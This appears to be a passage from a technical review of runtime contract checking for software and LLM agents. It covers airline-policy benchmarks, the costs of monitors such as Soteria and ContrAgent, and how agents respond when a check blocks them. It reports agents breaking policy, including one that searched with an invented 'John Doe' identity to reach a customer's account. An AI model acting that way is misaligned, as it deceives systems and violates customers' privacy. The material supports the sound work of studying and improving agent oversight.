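The larger difficulty is deciding which side of a disagreement is wrong. In these tasks the benchmark's answer key contradicts its policy. Choi and colleagues note that one would normally correct the key to match the policy. For their experiment, they instead treated the key as the airline's true wishes and the policy as faulty. The records are consistent with either choice, so a model can't tell from the records alone whether the airline wants to refund these passengers.

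Choi and colleagues assume a trusted developer who knows the right answer. But a developer who explains that insurance covers a change of plans is deciding how the airline spends its money, perhaps without realising it. It would be safer for PolicyBank to propose each revision to the people responsible for the policy, with the conversation that prompted it and a list of past requests whose outcome would change. This is practical because PolicyBank's notes are in structured plain language.

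The rules should never be revised directly from passenger feedback, since a passenger who wants a refund has a reason to say the policy is wrong. Choi and colleagues leave the handling of misleading or hostile feedback to future work.

### Stronger models and missing information

The reason to expect better models to solve the problem is that translation has improved quickly. The best results on Planetarium's problems went from about a third correct to nearly all correct in two years. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 with a formal planner solved every problem in three of four sets and more than 90% in the fourth. If an airline's policy were as explicit as these problem descriptions, people would have little reason to write the formulas by hand.

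But Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions are close in structure to the formal answer, unlike what people normally write. Detail also matters. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), describing constraints in more detail raised the average score of a range of open models from 0.33 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect. The models still made many mistakes with the detailed text, so a lack of information explains only part of their errors.

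*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares three ways of applying rules to the same facts about tools and tasks: a logic program, a set of hand-written scores and thresholds, and a language model. With complete rules, all three judged all 20 scenarios correctly. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations of tools and about tools that do more than they declare. The result suggests that the completeness of the rules matters more than the choice of evaluator, although the test was small and the researchers designed the system they were testing.

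Without feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 30% of PolicyBank's airline variations and Gemini 3 Pro on 1%, though each solved more than 60% of the original airline tasks. The scores are low partly because Choi and colleagues built the variations from tasks that both models had failed. Still, a more capable model that followed the written policy more faithfully would do worse on them, because the expected answers contradict that policy.

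Stronger models will probably avoid most mistakes like the one that penalised business-class passengers for buying insurance, because the airline's other rules show that such a penalty can't be right. But these models can't work out from the policy whether a change of plans counts as unforeseen, because the airline may never have decided.

A model can still make it easier to ask the airline's staff for a decision. It could write a formula for each reading of the insurance rule, and a solver could then find a passenger for whom the formulas give different results, such as someone with insurance whose meeting has been moved. The staff can decide whether that passenger should get a refund without reading either formula.

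## The cost of checking at run time

The computer has to evaluate a contract on every run, whether a person or a model wrote it. The time and memory this takes depend on how often the check runs, how much data it reads, and whether the program has to save old data for comparison.

### One rule about duplicates

Suppose an airline's program keeps a list of reservation numbers. The routine that adds a number has a precondition that the number isn't already in the list. To test this, the program compares the new number with every number already there. The first insertion needs no comparisons, the second needs one, and so on, so n insertions need

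0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

comparisons. For 10,000 insertions that is 49,995,000, or about 50 million. Adding a number to the end of a list takes about one step, so the check does roughly 5,000 times as much work as the routine it protects.

If we assume the computer makes 100 million comparisons a second, the checks take half a second in total, which users may not notice. But the work grows with the square of the list's length. A million insertions would need about 500 billion comparisons and take 83 minutes.

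The same rule takes far more computation to check as an invariant. "No two numbers in the list are equal" doesn't identify the new number, so a simple check compares every pair. Checking after each of 10,000 insertions requires about 167 billion comparisons. At the same speed, they would take 28 minutes instead of half a second.

The programmer can avoid nearly all of this by keeping an index of the numbers, which lets the program find a number in about one step however long the list is. The index takes extra memory, and a check that relies on it gives wrong answers if the index and the list ever differ.

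Postconditions that mention old values add more work, because the program has to save those values before the call. The condition "count = old count + 1" requires saving only one number. A complete postcondition, such as the one Polikarpova and colleagues wrote for merge_right, refers to the whole old list. Since the routine overwrites that list, the program has to copy it first and compare the copy with the new list afterwards. For 10,000 insertions, the program copies about 50 million elements and makes about as many comparisons.

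Even so, Polikarpova and colleagues saw no significant slowdown when they tested Eiffel's library with strong contracts, probably because random tests mostly build small data structures. Ten insertions into an empty list need only 45 comparisons to rule out duplicates. The result is encouraging for testing, but it is little evidence of how much such contracts would slow a program that handles a million reservations.

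### Memory checks in C

Some conditions take a lot of time or memory to check because the program doesn't normally keep the information they need. In C, a pointer holds the address of some data but not the size of the block of memory around it. A contract may require that a pointer refers to at least n readable characters, but C has no built-in way to test this.

*An Optimized Memory Monitoring for Runtime Assertion Checking of C Programs* (Kosmatov, Petiot and Signoles) describes a way to monitor memory for E-ACSL, a contract language for C. A translator adds the checks to the program, along with code that records when the program reserves, fills or releases a block of memory. The program therefore does extra work even on lines that have no contract.

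One example is a function that searches an array for a character. Its contract has separate cases for when the character is in the array and when it isn't. To find out which case applies, the generated code searches the array twice before the function searches it. If the character is in position 500, the program reads 1,500 characters instead of 500. It also consults its memory records before each of the 1,000 extra reads, because a check must not crash the program by reading from a bad address.

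Kosmatov and colleagues timed small programs with and without the checks. The last column gives the time before they added an analysis that decides which variables need records:

| Program | No checks | Checks | Checks without the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 0.12 s | 1.25 s | 3.86 s |
| Bubble sort | 0.22 s | 6.90 s | 32.58 s |
| Quicksort | 0.01 s | 0.13 s | 0.48 s |
| Matrix multiplication | 0.01 s | 8.75 s | 9.01 s |
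| Merge sort | 0.01 s | 7.63 s | 513.85 s |

The checks made insertion sort about 10 times slower, bubble sort about 31 times slower, and matrix multiplication somewhere between about 600 and 1,750 times slower. The reported times for matrix multiplication give a ratio of 875, but the range is wide because the time without checks is rounded to a hundredth of a second. But the checks also exposed all 227 faulty variants of five small programs with detailed contracts.

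The analysis works backwards through the program from each contract and records only the variables that could affect it. On average, this reduced the number of recorded variables by 78% and the running time by 66%. Soteria's verifier similarly saves work by logging only calls to tools named in at least one policy rule.

How the program stores its records also affects its speed. Kosmatov and colleagues chose a tree that groups addresses by their leading digits. They compared it with a tree that moves recently used entries to the top, which some earlier tools used. The second tree was three times faster for merge sort, but took 399 seconds instead of 9 for matrix multiplication, because the program kept switching between blocks and the tree kept rearranging itself without benefit.

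These overheads are for one demanding kind of check in tiny programs, so we can't generalize from them to all contracts. A check that a refund is positive, for example, reads one number and needs no records.

### Checks removed before shipping

A program that runs ten times slower may be acceptable in overnight tests but not on a customer's computer. So programmers have often used checks during testing and removed them from the version they sell.

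In the early 2000s, Microsoft's Office programs contained more than a quarter of a million assertions, mainly for use in testing. A team could run a huge set of tests unattended overnight. When an assertion failed, the computer saved the state of the program, and a programmer examined it the next morning. The location of the first failed assertion often showed where the fault was, before a crash could destroy the evidence.

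Teams often left the assertions out of the version for customers, to avoid run-time overhead and error reports that would confuse customers in the middle of their work. But many teams kept them in and wrote code to handle failures, for example by recovering in a way that made sense to the customer. They reasoned that a program that continues after an assertion fails is in a state nobody has tested.

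Buyers sometimes prefer a slower program that checks for errors. In the 1960s, Hoare designed a compiler for the British computer maker Elliott Brothers that checked every access to an array against the array's limits. The checks slowed programs considerably, but customers didn't even want an option to turn them off, because they knew how often the checks caught errors in real use.

A company that removes the checks gets no warning when the program fails in a situation its tests didn't cover. Suppose the airline tests its refund program on fares in euros and dollars, then removes the check that a refund can't exceed the fare. If a fare in yen later exposes a rounding error, the program pays the wrong amount and nobody notices until the accounts don't balance. The Ariane engineers made a similar trade when they left three variables unprotected.

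Removing only the checks that have been proven unnecessary would be safer. Static analysis can sometimes prove this for ordinary code, but not for the choices of a language model.

### Checks beside a model call

Saving time on simple checks matters much less for agents, because calls to the model are so slow. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts a typical call to a leading model at one to three seconds. A computer could make the 50 million comparisons in the duplicates example in less time than that.

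*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* gives the time that different safeguards add to a customer-service task in SOPBench. The task takes 1.96 seconds without any procedure or safeguard. The medians are:

| Safeguard | Extra time per task | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | 0.135 s | 7% |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 0.905 s | 46% |
| Second model judges each call | 1.34 s | 68% |

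Written instructions add run time because the model has to process a longer text. They add nearly seven times as much as ContrAgent's checks do.

Most of ContrAgent's 0.135 seconds probably comes from something other than checking. The median check on SOPBench takes 0.097 milliseconds, so reaching 0.135 seconds would require about 1,400 tool calls, more than an agent can make in a two-second task. The rest may come from the model's replies after ContrAgent blocks a call, when the agent has to choose another step.

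Xiao and colleagues also measured the checks on other benchmarks, all on a laptop:

| Benchmark | Contracts | Median per call | Slowest 1% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | 38 to 65 | 0.097 ms | over 0.272 ms |
| AgentDojo | 8 to 14 | 0.162 ms | over 0.933 ms |
| τ²-Bench | 43 | 0.592 ms | over 1.380 ms |

As with the list of reservations, the amount of data a check reads affects its running time more than the number of contracts does. AgentDojo has far fewer contracts than SOPBench, but its checks take longer because the monitor has to search the results of earlier calls to see whether an address or account number came from one of them. Most of the important predicates on SOPBench test whether the agent called a tool and whether the call succeeded.

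For comparison, Xiao and colleagues give rough times for other defences on AgentDojo: 50 milliseconds per call for a trained classifier that detects hidden instructions, 100 for a commercial-style guardrail called LlamaFirewall, and 500 for a language model that filters the available tools.

### Long traces

A monitor can also become slower as the trace grows. ContrAgent avoids this by rewriting each formula after every event, so it needs only the current formula and a few counters, not the whole history. The time each check takes depends on the rule and the event but not on the length of the trace.

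Soteria's monitor evaluates its rules on the whole trace at each call, and many of the rules compare pairs of calls. If the monitor simply tried every pair each time, a trace of k calls would need k² comparisons per rule. Over a task of 40 calls, one rule would need

1² + 2² + … + 40² = 22,140

comparisons, and the 24 airline rules together would need about 530,000. That should take well under a second, and a sensible program would skip most of the pairs. He and colleagues call the monitor's overhead negligible. For an agent that works for days and makes 10,000 calls, however, the same method would need about 8 trillion comparisons, so a designer would have to use indexes or a method like ContrAgent's.

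### What the figure of 10 milliseconds leaves out

Bhardwaj presents a contract system for agents with preconditions, invariants, rules on permitted actions, and steps for recovering from violations. According to the paper's summary, it adds less than 10 milliseconds per action. The detailed measurements are less uniform:

| Conditions in the contract | Time per action |
|---|---|
| 12 | under 10 ms |
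| 50 | under 15 ms |
| 100 | under 25 ms |

Another passage gives a checking time of under 10 milliseconds for up to 100 conditions, which conflicts with the last two rows. The difference hardly matters when a model call takes one to three seconds.

The measurement leaves out a larger source of overhead, which is producing the values to be checked. One of Bhardwaj's example conditions requires a reply to score at least 0.7 for tone. Comparing a score with 0.7 takes almost no time, but another program first has to read the reply and produce the score. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the system doesn't compute such values and that supplying them may require separate machine-learning models.

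In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini read the agent's reply after each turn and judged all 12 conditions in a single call. The contract check took less than 10 milliseconds, but this figure excludes the time for that call. For a condition on tone, a realistic estimate has to include it.

Recovery adds more calls, because when a reply breaks one of the less serious rules, the system prompts the agent's model to rewrite it, at most once per turn. Six-turn sessions averaged about six such violations, so rewriting could nearly double the calls to the agent's model. Bhardwaj reports 2,520 model calls for 420 six-turn sessions, exactly one per turn, so this count apparently leaves out the judge's calls and the rewritten replies.

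An airline can keep the overhead of run-time checks low by choosing conditions it can test with data it already has. For example, checking that a refund is no more than the fare takes two numbers from the reservation record, while checking that the agent was polite about the refund takes a model or a person.

### The price of a plan

Soteria's checks cost little, but the plans it checks are expensive. He and colleagues report the average price of model use per task, with and without Soteria. Toolathlon is a benchmark of long tasks with files and office tools:

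| Model | Airline, no safeguard | Airline, Soteria | Toolathlon, no safeguard | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.031 | $0.125 | $0.045 | $0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.020 | $0.134 | $0.212 | $0.037 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.076 | $0.132 | $0.341 | $0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.318 | $0.796 | $0.972 | $0.431 |

On the airline tasks, Soteria costs between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as the agent alone because it writes a new plan each time the passenger says something. If a passenger asks to cancel, then gives a reason, then changes the request, Soteria writes three plans. A Toolathlon task has only one instruction, so it needs one plan.

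Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent on Toolathlon with all four models. He et al. attribute this to fewer wasted steps, because the agent has a plan to follow and the checks stop bad calls early. Some of the saving may also come from leaving more tasks unfinished. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 19% of the tasks, while the unguarded agent completed 30%, counting those in which it broke a rule.

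Most of the extra cost on the airline tasks comes from writing plans. With GPT-5.4-mini, an agent that writes a plan and follows it without verification costs $0.102 per task. Adding verification raises this to $0.150, since the model has to rewrite plans that fail. The complete system, with sub-plans and the run-time monitor, costs less than that, at $0.125. With Gemini 3 Flash, however, adding the monitor raised the cost slightly, so the monitor's effect on model use seems to vary.

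The price per task also doesn't reflect how many tasks the agent gets right. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed 34% of the airline tasks without a violation when unguarded and 60% with Soteria. Each violation-free success therefore cost about 9 cents without Soteria and 21 cents with it. An extra 12 cents is very little if a wrong refund costs the airline several hundred dollars.

The passenger's waiting time may be a bigger problem than the money. With Soteria's limits of ten seconds per node and nine attempts, the proofs for a typical plan of eight nodes could take up to 12 minutes. Actual waits should be far shorter, since nearly half of the plans with sub-plans passed on the first attempt and a simple proof can finish long before its time limit. He and colleagues suggest storing verified plans and reusing them for similar requests. Cancelling one reservation is much like cancelling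 another, so an airline could pay to verify a cancellation plan once and use it thousands of times.

### A budget for 40 tool calls

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls to complete a long task, and its model takes 2 seconds to choose each one. Leaving aside the time the tools need, the task takes 80 seconds without checks. If m is the model's time per call and c is the time per check, n calls take

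n × (m + c)

and the checks lengthen the task by the fraction c/m.

Three monitor designs give very different results. The times for the agent's model (2 seconds), a judge (1 second) and a database lookup (50 milliseconds) are assumptions. A symbolic check, in which ordinary code tests the trace, takes 0.6 milliseconds, ContrAgent's median on τ²-Bench. Each judge call is priced at $0.0012, the average per model call in Bhardwaj's main experiment.

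| Design | Time per check | Extra time | Increase | Extra model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic predicates on the trace | 0.6 ms | 0.024 s | 0.03% | none |
| Model as judge | 1 s | 40 s | 50% | $0.048 |
| Symbolic predicates after one database lookup | 50.6 ms | 2 s | 2.5% | none |

Symbolic predicates on the trace run so quickly that an airline has no reason to turn them off to save time. When a check blocks a call, the model takes another 2 seconds to choose a different step, which is as long as 3,300 symbolic checks take. False alarms will therefore usually slow an agent down more than the checking itself.

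The third design is often the realistic one for an airline. ContrAgent's 0.6 milliseconds doesn't include database lookups, but the monitor needs a current record to confirm that no flight has departed. The time a lookup takes depends almost entirely on the system that holds the record. If a partner airline's system takes 2 seconds to respond, a lookup before each of the 40 calls would double the length of the task and make the symbolic design slower than the model judge.

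The airline can spend less time on checks by checking less often. If only 10 of the 40 calls change any data, the monitor could look up the relevant records before and after each of those 10. That makes 20 lookups, which take 1 second at 50 milliseconds each. The lookups before each call also provide the old values needed to check a frame condition. The monitor should compare only the records the agent was about to change. If it compared a million reservations before and after each of the 10 calls, it would read 20 million records to check one passenger's request.

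Reusing earlier lookups would save more time, but the records might be out of date. An hour-old record is probably good enough for a seat preference, but a refund justifies spending another 50 milliseconds to get a current one.

The time a lookup takes also depends on whether the agent or the monitor makes it. Soteria's flown-status rule requires the agent to call the checking tool itself, and choosing that call takes the model time. Under the assumptions above, the lookup takes a little over 2 seconds if the agent makes it and 50 milliseconds if the monitor does.

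These proportions will change as models become faster. If the agent's model took 0.2 seconds per call, the task would take 8 seconds, and the same 2 seconds of database lookups would lengthen it by 25% instead of 2.5%. Faster models might also reduce the time a judge takes, but they would not speed up the airline's database.

The main drawback of a model judge is delay, since 40 judgments cost about 5 cents. Judging only the 10 calls that change data would cut the delay from 40 seconds to 10, but the judge would then miss harmful lookups, such as one that retrieves a passenger's address for a stranger.

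## What happens when a check fails

Suppose the airline agent requests a refund of $600 for a ticket that cost $300, and the monitor detects the mistake before any money moves. It has six possible responses:

- log the violation and let the payment through
- block the payment and tell the agent why
- stop the whole run
- retry the step, in case the cause was temporary
- repair the request, for example by correcting the amount to $300
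- ask a person to decide

Logging the failure is enough for a slightly curt message to a passenger, but here it would let the wrong amount go through and cost the airline $300. Retrying may help if the bank's computer didn't respond, but not if the amount is wrong. Repairing the amount requires a reliable source for the right one, and asking a person makes the passenger wait. Programming languages offer several of the same choices.

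### Rescue and retry in Eiffel

When a condition fails in Eiffel, the program raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the routine. A routine can have a "rescue" clause, which runs only after an exception. This one attempts a payment up to three times:

```
pay_refund (amount: INTEGER)
    local
        failures: INTEGER
    do
        bank.pay (amount)
    rescue
        failures := failures + 1
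        if failures < 3 then
            retry
        end
    end
```

The variable "failures" starts at zero and keeps its value when "retry" sends the program back to the "do" line. After the third failure, the rescue clause ends without a retry. The routine then fails and passes the exception to its caller, which may have its own rescue clause.

When a check fails, Meyer allows a routine only to try again and fulfil its contract, or to restore the invariant and report failure to the caller. It may not continue as if the contract had held. A monitor that blocks a tool call and returns the reason does something similar, with the language model as the caller.

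The payment routine is dangerous, though, because it could pay up to three times if the bank's replies are lost. When a tool fails during a call, for example because of a network timeout, Soteria's stricter mode similarly returns the error to the model, which stays at the same point in the plan and tries again. Retrying is harmless for a lookup, but for a refund the airline should first check whether the payment went through, or send the same reference number each time so that the bank can ignore repeats.

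### Four modes in C++26

C++26, the next edition of the standard for the C++ programming language, adds contracts. A programmer can write a precondition like this:

```
void pay_refund(int amount, int fare)
    pre(amount <= fare);
```

The effect of a false condition depends on the mode in which the check runs. *Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable* (2025), a proposal to the committee that writes the standard, lists four modes. For a refund of 600 on a fare of 300, they work as follows:

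| Mode | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Pays the refund |
| Observe | Calls a handler, which can log the violation, then pays the refund |
| Enforce | Calls the handler, then ends before paying |
| Quick-enforce | Ends immediately, without calling the handler |

In "enforce" mode, the handler can also raise an exception, which lets the program recover as it would in Eiffel. "Observe" mode suits a new condition that nobody fully trusts yet, such as a safety predicate that the airline has tried only on recorded conversations.

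The line of code above doesn't state the mode. GCC, a widely used compiler, has supported the four modes since version 16.1 in April 2026. According to wrocpp's *contracts 2026* (2026), it uses "enforce" by default, but whoever builds the program can choose another mode. Someone who writes a check therefore can't be sure that it will ever run. *Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable* proposes "hardened" conditions, which would allow only the two modes that end the program. An airline needs a similar distinction, because its rule on refund amounts should always block, while its rule on tone can stay in "observe".

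C++26 isn't final yet. Sutter (2026) reported in *C++26 is done!* that the committee first completed the technical work in March 2026. A 12-week approval vote began on 31 July, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute, which still lists the 2024 edition as the published one. The committee then reopened the work and completed it again in November. Sutter (2026) writes in *C++26 is done (again)!* that most of the six-day meeting went to a second set of international comments, mainly about contracts, and that the committee plans a second approval vote. The modes in the final text may therefore differ in detail from those in the table.

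### Stopping halfway through a refund

Ending the program is often the safest response to an error because it prevents further mistakes, but ending it partway through a sequence of actions can leave the world in a bad state. If the agent cancels a reservation and the monitor stops the run before the refund is issued, the passenger loses both the seat and the money. Issuing the refund first shifts the loss to the carrier, because a stop before the cancellation leaves the passenger with a refund and a valid seat.

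In an extreme case, the first Ariane 5 was destroyed because its navigation computers shut down after an error in an unneeded calculation. Logging the error and continuing would probably have been harmless.

Soteria stops after a broken postcondition, but the tool has already acted by then, so the passenger may be left waiting for a refund. A database can often undo a group of changes if one of them fails, but it can't undo a payment at a bank. The airline could try to book the passenger again, though someone else may have taken the seat.

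The airline can avoid many of these cases by testing as much as possible before the first irreversible step. For example, it can confirm the refund amount and the payment method before it cancels. If a check still fails after the cancellation, the monitor should record that a refund is due and pass the case to a person.

A check could block even that response. Three of Soteria's airline rules limit when the agent may transfer a passenger to a human clerk, and one of them requires it to check the flown status first. If the tool for that check isn't working, the monitor could block both the cancellation and the transfer. An airline should exempt from its rules at least one way of getting help.

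### Hard and soft conditions

Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts, from February 2026, treats a failed check differently depending on whether the condition is hard or soft. A hard condition, such as a spending limit or a ban on revealing personal data, must hold at every step, and a single violation breaks the contract. A soft condition, such as a professional tone, may fail if the agent recovers within k steps.

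Because a language model's output varies, Bhardwaj requires the contract to hold only with a certain probability. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters p, δ and k if two statements are true for a session of a given length:

- With probability at least p, every hard condition holds at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft conditions that hold falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

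Suppose a contract has ten soft conditions, with δ = 0.1 and k = 2. One of them may be false at any time. If three are false at step 4, at least two of those must hold again by step 6. The definition doesn't limit how often conditions can fail and recover, so an agent that is rude in every second message could satisfy the contract.

Recovery makes long sessions much more reliable in this model. Let q be the chance that a step complies and r the chance that the agent recovers after a violation. If steps are independent, the chance of T steps without a violation is qᵀ. The chance that the agent recovers from every violation is at least

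1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

For q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100, the first figure is 37% and the second is 95%. Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but the linear expression is only a lower bound. The exact probability under the same assumptions is (1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))ᵀ, which still decays exponentially, but more slowly.

The benefit of allowing recovery depends on what counts as recovery. An agent can make up for a curt message with a polite one, but it can't take back a passenger's address after sending it to a stranger. Conditions on actions that can't be undone have to be hard, and the only useful response to a failed check is to block the action.

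Bhardwaj's software reports a violation and continues, unless the user adds another response. In the experiments, the program prompted the model again after soft violations but only logged hard ones, even though hard violations are more serious. Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.2 hard violations per six-turn session under its contract.

In the main experiment, agents with a contract had 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session, while agents without one had 0 to 0.3. Bhardwaj attributes the difference to contracts revealing violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. But the figures for agents without a contract come from running the same evaluator on their sessions afterwards, which should have revealed those violations too. Either the contracts led agents to break more soft conditions, or the two measurements weren't equivalent.

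### What the drift bound assumes

Bhardwaj also gives a mathematical bound on drift, the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its contract. The drift score D runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of conditions the agent breaks with the difference between its recent actions and those in a reference session. The model for how D changes over time is

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the correction, and the last term is random noise. The correction grows with the drift until the two balance at α = γD. In the long run, the average drift is therefore

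D* = α/γ

If the agent drifts by 0.02 per turn and each turn's correction removes a tenth of the current drift, the average drift settles at 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. Doubling the strength of the correction would halve the average drift.

The result follows from the equation, which may not describe how agents behave. The equation assumes that α and γ stay constant, that the correction is always proportional to the drift, and that the noise follows a normal distribution. A correction might instead work for small lapses and fail for large ones, and the drift could then keep growing.

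Bhardwaj acknowledges that the long-run average also applies only after enough time has passed. In the example, an agent that starts with no drift would have an average drift of only about 0.14 after 12 turns.

Bhardwaj tested the prediction in 12-turn sessions with four models and reports that it was confirmed. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns, then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth. The other models also drifted more in the second half. This pattern doesn't match the prediction, because drift that starts below its long-run level should rise fastest at the beginning and then level off. The sessions without a contract had no drift score, so the experiment can't show that contracts reduced drift.

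The score also changes little when an agent takes a single harmful action. With 12 equally weighted conditions, one forbidden refund raises the share of broken conditions by only a twelfth, and only for that turn. An agent could stay well within a bound on average drift and still pay a large refund to the wrong person.

### How false alarms accumulate

A response also has a price when the check itself is wrong. Suppose each check rejects an acceptable step with probability f, independently of the others. It lets the step through with probability 1 − f, so a task with n checks passes untouched with probability

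(1 − f)ⁿ

A task with ten tool calls and five rules per call requires 50 checks. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, only about 61% of acceptable tasks of this size pass without interruption.

| False alarms per check | 10 checks | 50 checks | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |

The false-alarm rates of ContrAgent and similar monitors in earlier sections apply to whole runs, so they already include this effect.

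If the airline handles 1,000 acceptable cancellations a day and asks a clerk about every alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1% on each of 50 checks sends about 395 cancellations a day to clerks. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 33 hours a day, and clerks who see hundreds of false alarms may start approving everything. To let 95% of these cancellations through without a false alarm, the airline needs a rate of about 0.1% per check. Confirming that rate takes roughly 3,000 acceptable steps in a row without a false alarm.

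In practice, false alarms are rarely independent. The mistranslated insurance rule, for example, wrongly rejects the same group of business-class passengers every time. Such a mistake interrupts fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but retrying doesn't help the passengers it affects.

An interruption doesn't have to ruin the task, however. If the agent finds another acceptable way forward after a false alarm with probability r, the chance of getting through all n checks is

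(1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ

With f = 1%, n = 50 and r = 0.9, this is 95%, the same as if there were a tenth as many false alarms and the agent never recovered from them. Improving what the agent does after a block can therefore help as much as improving the checks.

### The verifier tax

A widely quoted result offers weak evidence that agents recover badly when a check fails. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that a monitor intercepted 94% of unsafe actions, yet fewer than 5% of tasks ended both correctly and without a violation. The survey calls this gap the "verifier tax" and describes it as the most consequential finding from any single study it covers, but rates its certainty "Very Low" because nobody has independently repeated the study.

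In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, using three arrangements and 2,970 runs in total. In the first arrangement, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model also planned each step and then acted as a verifier, which could reject a proposed action and give a reason. The third added explicit policy rules to the verifier's instructions. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the program carried out the third one anyway.

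Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed without a violation:

| Model | Arrangement | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | No verifier | 22.7%, 0.0% | 21.2%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Verifier | 25.3%, 0.7% | 20.0%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Verifier with policy rules | 23.3%, 0.0% | 21.5%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | No verifier | 28.7%, 0.7% | 4.9%, 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Verifier | 26.0%, 5.3% | 5.5%, 4.4% |
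| GLM-4-9B | Verifier with policy rules | 25.3%, 4.7% | 5.5%, 2.9% |

The 94% figure is only for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop domain. The rate of violation-free success was already between 0 and 2.6% without the verifier, so the verifier didn't cause the low rate. On the airline tasks, it seems to have helped GLM-4-9B slightly.

Both figures can be true partly because a single missed violation spoils a whole run. If an agent proposes ten violations and the verifier catches each with 94% probability, it catches all ten only 54% of the time.

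The main reason is probably that the verifier wasn't checking for one kind of violation. The audit after the runs counted any invented identifier as a violation, and found at least one in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer was unwilling to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search gave it access to an account, and the run received full credit on the benchmark. A verifier would probably have approved this search, because its instructions require it to approve every search for a customer's identity. The 94% therefore seems to cover mainly violations that the verifier could recognise.

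Sah and colleagues propose a fix in which ordinary code, rather than a model's judgment, would reject any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result, much as Soteria requires a refund amount to come from a reservation record. The customer's name or email would need an exception, since the agent has to get those from the conversation.

They also conclude that agents recover poorly from a block, since only about 5 to 21% of runs with a block succeeded. But the models failed most tasks even when nothing blocked them. Across the two arrangements with a verifier, 21.3% of runs with neither a block nor a tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7% of runs with blocks alone. Only 7.7% of runs with both a block and a tool error succeeded, perhaps partly because those tasks were harder.

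Allowing more attempts would hardly have helped. More than 95% of the verifier's rejection streaks ended after one rejection. In each of the 28 runs that reached the limit of three consecutive rejections, the verifier gave the same reason all three times, and only one of those runs succeeded.

In one airline run, the agent recovered well from a failed check. A passenger asked for a full refund on a booking supposedly made 10 hours earlier, but the record showed it was more than 24 hours old. The agent was about to process the refund when the verifier rejected the plan and explained why. The agent then told the passenger that the ticket didn't qualify, held to this when the passenger insisted, and transferred the case to a human clerk.

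The "tax" is real, since the arrangements with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. The study also found that two weak models with an incomplete verifier rarely finished their work safely. That doesn't show that blocking prevents agents in general from doing so, and leading models may behave quite differently.

### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria with stronger models on 207 tasks, of which 50 came from the airline, 114 from a shop and 43 from Toolathlon, the benchmark of long tasks with files and office tools. They compared it with an agent without a safeguard and with three other systems: NeMo Guardrails, which has a model judge each tool call; AgentSpec, which applies rules when the agent requests certain actions; and Bhardwaj's contracts.

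The table gives shares of tasks. "Clean" means that the agent completed the task without a violation. Every task Soteria completed was clean, so Soteria has only one column.

| Tasks | Model | Unguarded, completed | Unguarded, clean | Best other safeguard, clean | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% |
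| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 26.0% | 70.0% |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| Shop | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Shop | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 29.8% | 56.1% |
| Shop | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
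| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria had the highest violation-free success and 100% conformance in all 12 rows, while no other method's conformance exceeded 93%. In seven rows, all three other safeguards had less violation-free success than no safeguard. Blocking bad steps without helping the agent find good ones can evidently lower violation-free success, although many of these differences are only a few tasks.

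He et al. ran the other systems themselves, and the systems' developers might have set them up better. The description of the setup for Bhardwaj's contracts mentions checking conditions and tracking drift, but not blocking. If that version only reported violations, it's no surprise that the violations continued.

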